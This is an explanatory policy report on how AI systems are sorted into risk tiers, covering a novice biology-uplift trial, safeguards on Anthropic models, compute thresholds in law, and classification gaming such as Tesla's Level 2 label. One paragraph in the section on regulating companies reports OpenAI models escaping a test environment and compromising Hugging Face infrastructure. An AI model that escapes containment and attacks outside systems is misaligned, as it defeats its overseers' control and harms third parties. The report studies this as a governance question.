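*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The others could use the internet but not AI. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

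The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completion that the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completion that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual completion of all three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
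| Success at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success at growing cells, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but with only nine completions across both groups, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups was 0.24 to 2.62). Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

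Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

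In the transcripts, models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows physical technique better. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

In computer-based tests, by contrast, access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17% (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). A developer who relied only on such tests could overestimate how much a model helps someone working in a laboratory.

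The laboratory trial is fairly direct evidence about Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with a basic technical background. Most participants were undergraduates, and about four in five studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. One of the models they could use was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached its biological weapons threshold. The trial suggests that those safeguards came early, at least for novices, although it can't exclude that the models doubled their chances of success.

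The trial doesn't show what later models can do. In an Anthropic test of Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Still, no team's report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Mowshowitz expects a later model to bring a sudden improvement and doubts that this kind of test would reveal it in advance.

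### Cheap models in cyberattacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

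This suggests that the most capable model on the market may not cause the most harm. An attacker trying known techniques on thousands of poorly protected companies may care more about price and the lack of safeguards than about top test scores. Of the four factors in expected harm, cheap models seem to have increased the number of attempts more than the severity of each.

Capability may still matter despite this finding. A cheap model has to be good enough to run an attack, and today's cheap models may be more capable than the best models of a few years ago. A fixed capability threshold could therefore predict when attacks become practical, even if a model's rank among its competitors doesn't. But a developer's policy covers only its own models, so it can't stop attackers from using an open model that has crossed the same threshold.

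Resold access lets people bypass any checks the developer applies to its customers, so the same model becomes more dangerous when a reseller gets an account.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Capability alone doesn't determine risk. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to use it in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

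Fable and Mythos have the same capability and training compute, but either could be riskier. Suppose 1,000 Fable users want to misuse it and its safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten succeed. If five Mythos users want to do the same and nothing stops them, Fable is riskier. If Fable's safeguards instead stop 99.9%, only one person succeeds, and Mythos is riskier. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to know because people who plan to misuse a model rarely say so.

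A product's risk can also change after release. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, it sent questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, it cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it still barred sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The model's capability tier would not reflect this change, whether or not it made the product more dangerous.

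Access can change just as quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered Mythos-level models too disruptive for general release and allowed only a handful of organisations to use them, but released a public version less than three months later. Anthropic had also pulled earlier versions of Fable and Mythos because of government directives, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026).

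Anthropic's policy distinguishes capability from risk. It requires a report every three to six months that estimates the risk remaining after safeguards, and a capability threshold is only one input to that estimate.

### The case for capability tiers

Defenders of capability tiers can accept all of this evidence. The tiers are meant to prevent rare catastrophes, which a few years of incident records would probably miss, so their absence from the records doesn't prove the tiers wrong. A developer also has to choose safeguards before release, when there are no incidents to count. Waiting for evidence of harm could be disastrous if the first incident is an epidemic, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

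Harm may also be absent because developers put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models. On this view, Fable and Mythos are successes, because Anthropic recognised a dangerous capability and then limited either what users could ask or who could use the model.

Defenders can also point out that the novice trial was not designed to find the worst case. It tested older models with inexperienced users, and Hong and colleagues advise against using it to estimate the greatest risk from leading models. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) adds that capability tests show only the minimum a model can do, since a more skilful user may get more out of it.

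This defence is sound within limits, but it could also be used to defend a bad set of tiers. If a disaster would show that the tiers were right and the absence of one would show that the safeguards worked, incident records could never count against the tiers. The defence also has little bearing on everyday harm, such as bad medical advice or deleted files, which is most of what people report.

### Evidence that could settle the question

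Trials of models with their filters off would test capability directly. If newer models greatly increase people's success in the laboratory, the threshold marks a real danger and the filters matter. If they barely help, the developer may have set the threshold too low. These trials would have to be much larger than the first one. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It should also include people with more training, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

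Open models can help test whether capability thresholds predict harm. When an open model matches a restricted one's test scores, people can use similar abilities without the developer's safeguards. If the thresholds predict harm, serious misuse should become more common after open models cross them. If many people use such models for years and this doesn't happen, the thresholds probably mark the wrong abilities or overstate the danger.

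Cyberattacks could show soonest whether more capable models cause more harm. Caputo and colleagues expect AI to cause minor cyber harms before major ones, because attackers can exploit weak systems before they can break into well-protected ones. Existing systems for reporting attacks should detect many of these early cases. Unsophisticated attacks rose in autumn 2026, which is consistent with minor harms coming first. Successful attacks on better-protected targets as models improve would support the rest of the prediction.

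Records of blocked misuse could show whether safeguards are preventing harm. A developer could report how many people's dangerous requests it blocked and how many of those people appeared to have a serious plan. It could also check whether misuse rises when it loosens a filter. The August change to Fable's biology safeguards is a weak test of this, because Anthropic kept the restrictions on the most dangerous topics.

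All these tests would be more convincing if developers published their predictions before each release. A company could state how much it expects a model to raise the chance of a particular harm with and without safeguards, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues propose. A year of data could disprove a prediction about the number of successful attacks on small businesses, though a prediction about a once-in-a-century disaster would still be almost impossible to check.

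## Does training compute predict harm?

Nobody has tested whether models trained with more compute cause more harm, because the main incident databases do not record training compute. Indirect evidence suggests that compute is a useful early sign of what a general-purpose model may be able to do, but a poor guide to reported harm. Some well-documented harms, including sexual deepfakes and wrongly calculated benefits, came from systems far below every legal compute threshold.

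### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

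6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's limit of 10^25, but only 38% of California's limit of 10^26.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's.

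A second method multiplies the number of processors by their speed and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 processor at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 20,000 of them would need ten weeks to match Llama's total, or 25 weeks at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

Outsiders often lack the inputs for either method. In those cases, the research group Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's benchmark performance. These estimates can't help test whether compute predicts capability, because they depend on the assumption that it does.

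People also disagree about which computation to count. The EU AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial training run, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more computation. That argument has weakened since 2024 because developers now use much longer reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

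### Compute and revenue thresholds in law

The EU's training compute threshold is a tenth of California's and New York's (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Both states also use revenue.

| Law | Compute limit | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
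| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Above $500 million a year for the strictest duties | Publish a transparency report; larger developers must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | None for these duties | Assess and reduce risks, and monitor for safety incidents |
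| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26 | None | Notify the government and share safety test results |

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute limit, according to the National Law Review. The law also has a revenue test, which counts the revenue of the company's affiliates. A developer that meets only the compute test has lighter duties, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as a high-level transparency report.

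A developer's revenue is a better measure of its ability to pay for compliance than of the danger of its models. Training compute also partly reflects ability to pay. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that the largest training runs cost at least tens of millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers.

### From compute to capability

A compute limit predicts harm only if more compute makes models more capable, more capable models could do more damage, and that potential turns into actual damage. Even if each of these relationships is fairly strong, compute can be a weak predictor of harm. For example, the correlations at the three steps might be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If the relationships are linear and nothing else connects compute to harm, the correlation between compute and harm is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, and compute explains only about 6%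 of the variation in harm. The three correlations are invented, since nobody has measured all of them.

The link from compute to capability has the best evidence. Heim and Koessler cite research on scaling laws, which relate a model's training compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. But this relationship holds for a given design and training method, and developers keep improving both.

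Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about 27 months later. A model could then have the abilities that worried California's legislators with a tenth of the compute in their definition.

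DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less compute than Llama 3.1 405B but, according to DeepSeek's technical report, scored higher on a set of graduate-level science questions (59.1% to 51.1%) and on a mathematics test (90.2% to 73.8%). An EU official who looked only at compute would have examined Llama and ignored DeepSeek-V3. Two models from different companies don't refute the general trend, but they show that ranking individual models by compute can give the wrong order.

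The limits may now miss some leading models too. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers most, not all, of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

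This disclosure also casts doubt on forecasts of how many models will cross the limits, because the forecasts for 10^26 may be too high if other developers use less training compute, as Anthropic has. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. An undated Epoch AI count found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25.

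A fixed limit on training compute covers more models each year as companies spend more, including some that are no longer near the frontier. It can also miss capable models that were trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

Efficiency gains may help large developers most. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses techniques that work better in larger training runs. In his invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements work this way, small developers will catch up more slowly than the average figures imply, and compute will remain a better guide to capability.

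### Data, distillation and reasoning

The compute formula counts training tokens regardless of their content. Two models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens have the same training compute, even if one was trained on virology papers and the other's developer removed them from the data. The 2023 US executive order on AI partly allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

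Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, weakens the link further. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write 100 billion tokens and trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the calculation is:

- **Writing the data:** 2 × 405 billion × 100 billion ≈ 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP
- **Training the small model:** 6 × 10 billion × 100 billion = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

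The total is less than 1% of the EU's limit, even though the small model benefits from a teacher that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The small model may come close to its teacher on the tasks the data cover, but it won't match it at everything.

Improving a model after pre-training can also add a lot of capability for little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like an unimproved one trained with 2 × 10^26, which is twice California's limit.

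After training, users can spend more compute on each answer, for example by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as those above it. But a 100,000-fold increase might be mostly wasted on a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, unless researchers first found better ways to use the extra compute.

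*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds and found none that imposes duties based on computation done after training. Adding this computation to the training total would be difficult, because the same model would exceed the threshold for a customer who runs it for hours but not for one who wants a quick reply.

Pre-training loss is one alternative to compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the loss curve for Anthropic's models. Loss should reflect better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids one of compute's main weaknesses. But it is measured before reinforcement learning,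 the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it would miss much of the progress that compute limits miss. Kaplan also sees drawbacks to basing limits on loss.

### From capability to recorded harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more harm from more capable models. People can misuse the models' abilities, and more people will use and rely on the models, so failures can do more harm. Wider use could make compute a good predictor of total harm even if high-compute models were safer per conversation.

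Safeguards can matter more than training compute. DeepSeek's models fell below California's compute limit in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but US government tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Although the tests measured vulnerability rather than actual harm, they are a reason to doubt that models below the limit are safer.

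Nobody can calculate what share of incident reports involve a model trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, because the reports often don't name the model. A researcher who identified the models would still need estimates of their training compute that don't come from test scores.

Individual cases show that serious harm doesn't require much compute. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, took 150,000 A100 GPU-hours, according to its model card. That is at most 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the EU's threshold and a six-hundredth of California's. People have used the model and its offshoots to make sexual images of real people, including children.

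Narrow systems can cause harm with far less compute. Neither Arkansas's faulty algorithm for home-care hours nor COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, would come near any of these limits. The harm came from the authority that institutions gave to the results, and institutions can give a result that much authority however little compute produced it.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that other laws should deal with such systems. Heim and Koessler were writing about general-purpose models and large-scale harm to society, and they say that most AI rules should not depend on compute. The deepfake and benefits cases are evidence against using compute as a general predictor of harm, but they show little about whether it can identify models capable of a catastrophe.

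### A filter or a measure of risk?

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, it costs little to calculate, and a cloud provider can help verify it without seeing the model. Risk assessments and capability tests are better proxies for harm, but they come too late or cost too much to apply to every model. Regulators would use them after a model has been flagged, to decide which safeguards it needs.

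Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed compute thresholds to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler accept some of her concerns but reply that her critique lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They argue that efficiency gains make thresholds less effective gradually, so regulators have time to adjust them.

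Much of this dispute depends on which errors a filter makes. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, ten of which could enable a disaster, and a compute limit flags 50 models, including nine of the ten. The limit is a poor measure of risk, since 41 of the 50 flagged models are harmless, but it works well as a filter because regulators can find nine dangerous models by assessing 50 models instead of 1,000. If better training methods later put five of the ten below the limit, the filter will miss those five, however carefully regulators test the models it flags.

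Heim and Koessler's defence is therefore strong against the complaint that compute flags too many harmless models, but weaker against Hooker's concern about dangerous models that fall below the limit. DeepSeek-V3 and Anthropic's disclosure make that concern more serious than it was in 2024, although neither shows that a model below the limit has caused a disaster.

The limit is also hard to adjust. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, but a lower limit would cover more small developers and more harmless models. Heim and Koessler would raise it if models above the limit turned out to pose little risk. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

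Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support well-designed thresholds, some reject them and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. It also describes a trade-off between compute, which regulators can measure reliably but which may be a poor indicator of risk, and figures on actual use, which could be a good indicator but are hard to get. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds favour whatever can be measured, even where the underlying risk can't be.

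### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Regulators could then look at how a company secures, tests and internally uses its models, without first deciding whether each new version crosses a regulatory threshold. Distillation and longer reasoning would matter less, because the company would have the same duties whatever method it used.

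In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outcome depended partly on how well OpenAI had isolated the test, whatever the models' training compute. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the event was reportable under the EU's law. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the event did not meet the reporting threshold of SB 53, the state's AI safety law. A law that covers the right company can therefore still miss an incident if it defines incidents too narrowly.

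Grok is another reason to look at the company. xAI trained the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP, but the company's best-documented harm came from sexualised images people made with Grok's image generator. A rule for large developers could cover both the model and the image generator, while a compute threshold would cover the generator only if its own training compute exceeded the threshold.

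The approach can miss a dangerous model released by a small company. According to SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Company size is also a weak indicator of harm per use. Large developers probably have most of the users and therefore many of the incidents, so a study would need the same usage data that is missing for compute.

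California may move further from relying on size. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Regulators would be less likely to miss a small developer, but they would lose much of the advantage of filtering by compute, which was that they could leave most companies alone.

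## Which classifications are easiest to game?

Classifications by human role seem to be the easiest to game. A company can often change its label by rewording a manual or adding a reviewer, and outsiders can rarely check whether the person does the job the label describes. The best-documented disputes also concern these classifications, although each may have an innocent explanation. Companies could also game tiers based on deployment domain, capability or compute, but there is no clear public case of an AI developer doing so.

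Gaming a classification means changing a system or its label to reach a tier with lighter requirements without lowering the risk. Making a product safer to reach that tier isn't gaming, because the rule exists to encourage safer products.

### When gaming pays

A company that cares only about money will move a product to a lighter tier when:

compliance cost saved > cost of the change + (chance of getting caught × penalty)

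Suppose a bank's loan software refuses applicants automatically, which puts it in a strict tier whose extra audits and record-keeping cost $2 million a year. A lighter tier covers software that only advises staff, and a bank that wrongly claims it risks a $10 million fine. The figures are invented and cover one year.

| What the bank does | Cost of the change | Chance of a fine | Expected total cost | Net saving | Wrong refusals |
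|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords its documents to say that staff decide | $50,000 | 5% | $550,000 | $1.45 million | Same |
| Hires staff who accept every result without checking | $300,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | Same |
| Hires enough trained staff to check each case | $1.5 million | 0% | $1.5 million | $500,000 | Fewer |

Rewording the documents changes only the system's label. Hiring staff who check nothing does change the system, but it doesn't protect applicants. It is also the most profitable choice, because a regulator who visits the bank will find the staff in place.

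Better enforcement would change the bank's choice. If the regulator caught both kinds of gaming 15% of the time, rewording would cost $1.55 million and unchecked approvals $1.8 million, so proper checking would be the cheapest way out of the strict tier. The bank would still end up in the lighter tier, but it would wrongly refuse fewer applicants.

The model leaves out reputation, honest mistakes and the many companies that obey rules even when cheating would be profitable. But it suggests that an axis is easy to game when companies can cheaply change a system's tier, are unlikely to be caught, and would face very different duties in the neighbouring tier.

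### Weight limits for Japanese cars

The best measurements of this behaviour come from outside AI. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied Japan's fuel-economy rules, whose targets drop in steps as cars get heavier. Suppose cars under 1,500 kg must travel 16 km on a litre of fuel and all others only 14 km. A 1,450 kg car that travels 14.5 km per litre fails, but its maker may be able to get it to pass by adding 50 kg instead of improving the engine.

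If carmakers do this, unusually many cars should weigh just enough to qualify for a lower target, a pattern economists call bunching. Ito and Sallee estimated from the size of the bunching that carmakers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rules, by 110 kg on average.

The extra weight worked against the purpose of the rules, because heavier cars burn more fuel. It also made the cars more dangerous to people outside them. In a rough calculation based on the value of a life and the link between vehicle weight and deaths, Ito and Sallee put the resulting loss at about $1 billion a year.

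Nobody had to lie about a car's weight, and a regulator could have confirmed every figure by weighing the cars. Accurate measurement therefore prevents relabelling, but it doesn't prevent real changes that satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose.

A rule can be worth having even if companies game it. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target for all cars when carmakers couldn't trade credits for beating the target. They spread the cost of compliance more evenly, and the distortion in car weight cancelled only part of that benefit.

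Some AI laws exempt smaller companies, and the evidence on how firms respond to size limits is mixed. Ito and Sallee cite one study in which livestock farms shrank to stay under a limit. In another, polluting firms moved to counties with weaker air-quality rules, but the researchers found no sign that firms had changed their size to avoid regulation.

These results show that companies respond to sharp cutoffs when the property being measured is easy to change, but they can't show how often AI developers do so. Weight is more like training compute, which is also a physical quantity, than like a label such as "Level 2", which a manufacturer can assign without changing the car.

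### Tesla's letters to California

The longest public dispute over an automation label concerns Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) package. In late 2020, Tesla was testing City Streets, a feature that steers through urban traffic, with a small group of employees and customers. California regulates cars as autonomous only at Level 3 and above, so the feature's level determined which rules applied.

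Companies such as Waymo and Zoox used professionally trained test drivers and reported every crash to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), according to GovTech's *DMV Remains Mum on Safety Probe of Self-Driving Teslas* (2022), a reprinted Los Angeles Times article. They also reported disengagements, the moments when the system failed or a person had to intervene. If the DMV had classed Tesla's cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash those cars had on public roads, even under manual control (Claims Journal, *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test*, 2022).

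Tesla told the DMV in a November 2020 letter that City Streets "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". The letter listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather (Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021)).

In December Tesla added that it expected no improvements that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task, so the final release would also be Level 2. The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous, To "Remain Largely Unchanged"* quotes the letter at length. Tesla also reported no disengagements for 2020, saying it had not tested any autonomous vehicles on California's public roads.

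The California DMV (2021) released records of a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021. The DMV asked about a forecast by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that its cars would reach Level 5 by the end of the year. Tesla's CJ Moore replied that this did not match "engineering reality". To move above Level 2, the cars would have to drive roughly one or two million miles between driver interventions. The trial then covered 824 vehicles, 71 of them driven by non-employees, and participants had driven more than 153,000 miles.

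By that measure, the trial covered too few miles to show Level 3 performance, even if no driver had intervened. But the measure is questionable, because SAE International's standard assigns levels by design intent, not performance.

Tesla's descriptions of its technology varied with the audience.

| Date | Audience | Description |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | California DMV | City Streets keeps the car at Level 2 |
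| December 2020 | California DMV | The final release of City Streets will also be Level 2 |
| Early 2021 | The public, from Musk | Level 5 by the end of the year |
| March 2021 | California DMV | Still "firmly" at Level 2 |
| From May 2021 | Customers, on Tesla's website | A system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" |

### The Level 2 loophole

Critics call this use of the label the "Level 2 loophole". Widen and Koopman, in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), set out the case against Tesla. Widen is a law professor and Koopman an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous vehicles. Their argument has four steps:

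1. Under the SAE standard, a feature designed to become Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.
2. Tesla's website said that the system was designed to make trips with no action from the driver.
3. The test version of FSD was therefore Level 4, or Level 3 if Tesla expected the driver to take over after a failure. California's rules cover both.
4. Only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees may test such vehicles, and designees drive the manufacturer's cars. Tesla's customers drove their own, so Tesla was deploying autonomous vehicles without a permit.

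Widen and Koopman also found possible loopholes in Tesla's letters. Tesla promised not to "deploy" an autonomous feature without a permit, but that promise might not cover testing. It described the "final release" as Level 2, but a company can keep software in testing indefinitely. They found no unambiguous statement to the DMV that the test version was Level 2.

This last point is the weakest part of their case. In April 2021 the California DMV noted in a letter to Tesla that the company had "reiterated" that City Streets was currently Level 2, so the regulator at least had no doubt about what Tesla meant. The argument from design intent is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on the wording of the letters.

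Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing what a developer assumes its system can do now (the functional level) from what the developer hopes it will eventually do (the aspirational level). Smith, a legal scholar, agrees with Tesla that FSD was functionally driver assistance, because it plainly needed an attentive driver. But Tesla signaled that it aspired to full automation by naming the system "Full Self-Driving", and that it was still developing the system by calling it a "beta".

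Smith thinks a law on testing autonomous vehicles with a driver must cover systems that aren't yet safe without one, because otherwise it would cover nothing. He made the same criticism of Uber in 2016. He treated Tesla's Autopilot differently then, partly because Tesla did not call it self-driving and partly because owners used it mainly to get somewhere. By 2021 Tesla had adopted the term, and Musk had said the company needed a public trial because it could not test every combination of hardware and conditions itself.

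The critics disagree about which rule Tesla broke. Smith notes that California's law lets a manufacturer designate other people as test drivers, so he regards the trial as testing that ignored the testing rules. Widen and Koopman regard it as deployment. Smith adds that the DMV's regulations referred to an older edition of the SAE standard, which lacked the sentence about test drivers. That sentence may therefore not have bound Tesla in California, though it is good evidence of how engineers understand the levels.

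Tesla answered that the driver remained responsible at all times and that nothing in City Streets would change this. The DMV accepted that position, at least at first. Its director told a state senator in January 2022 that FSD was "outside the scope of DMV autonomous vehicle regulations" because it needed a human operator, but he promised to revisit the question. DMV officials cited technical work by a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. But Steven Shladover, an engineer in that group, told the Los Angeles Times that Tesla had made clear its design intent was autonomous driving.

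Tesla's label accurately described what its cars could do, but it is harder to reconcile with what the company told buyers it was building. Tesla could defend the difference by treating City Streets as a finished Level 2 feature and autonomous driving as a separate, later feature. The SAE levels apply to features, so any developer could make this argument for each new version of its software until a version no longer needs a driver.

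The dispute doesn't show that the label caused more crashes. A fair test would compare Tesla's customers with professional test drivers using similar software, but the label exempted Tesla from filing the reports needed for that comparison. Tesla still recorded failures internally, and Moore called them "disengagements" on the March 2021 call.

One remedy is to reduce what a company gains from the label. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, urged the US Congress to include Level 2 features in the rules for automated vehicles. If Level 2 and Level 4 carried similar reporting duties, a manufacturer would have less reason to choose one label over the other. But those duties would burden every maker of Level 2 cars, including those with no plans for driverless ones.

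### Marketing the same feature as self-driving

In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in Tesla's advertising were misleading and broke state law (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025)). The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to change its marketing before the sales suspension would take effect.

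Tesla had already renamed the package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

The DMV's case relied partly on the website sentence about trips with no action from the driver, which Widen and Koopman had quoted to show that Tesla was building a Level 4 system. The DMV used it to show that Tesla had misled buyers, because the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements appeared and still can't. The decision therefore supports Tesla's claim that its cars function at Level 2 but rejects what Tesla told its customers.

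If the critics are right about design intent, Tesla understated its level to the regulator and overstated it to buyers. Doing both could be worse than doing either alone, since lighter rules would apply to cars whose owners expected too much of them. However, the finding on marketing does not depend on the charge about the regulator, and the DMV has not said in its announcements that Tesla broke the testing rules.

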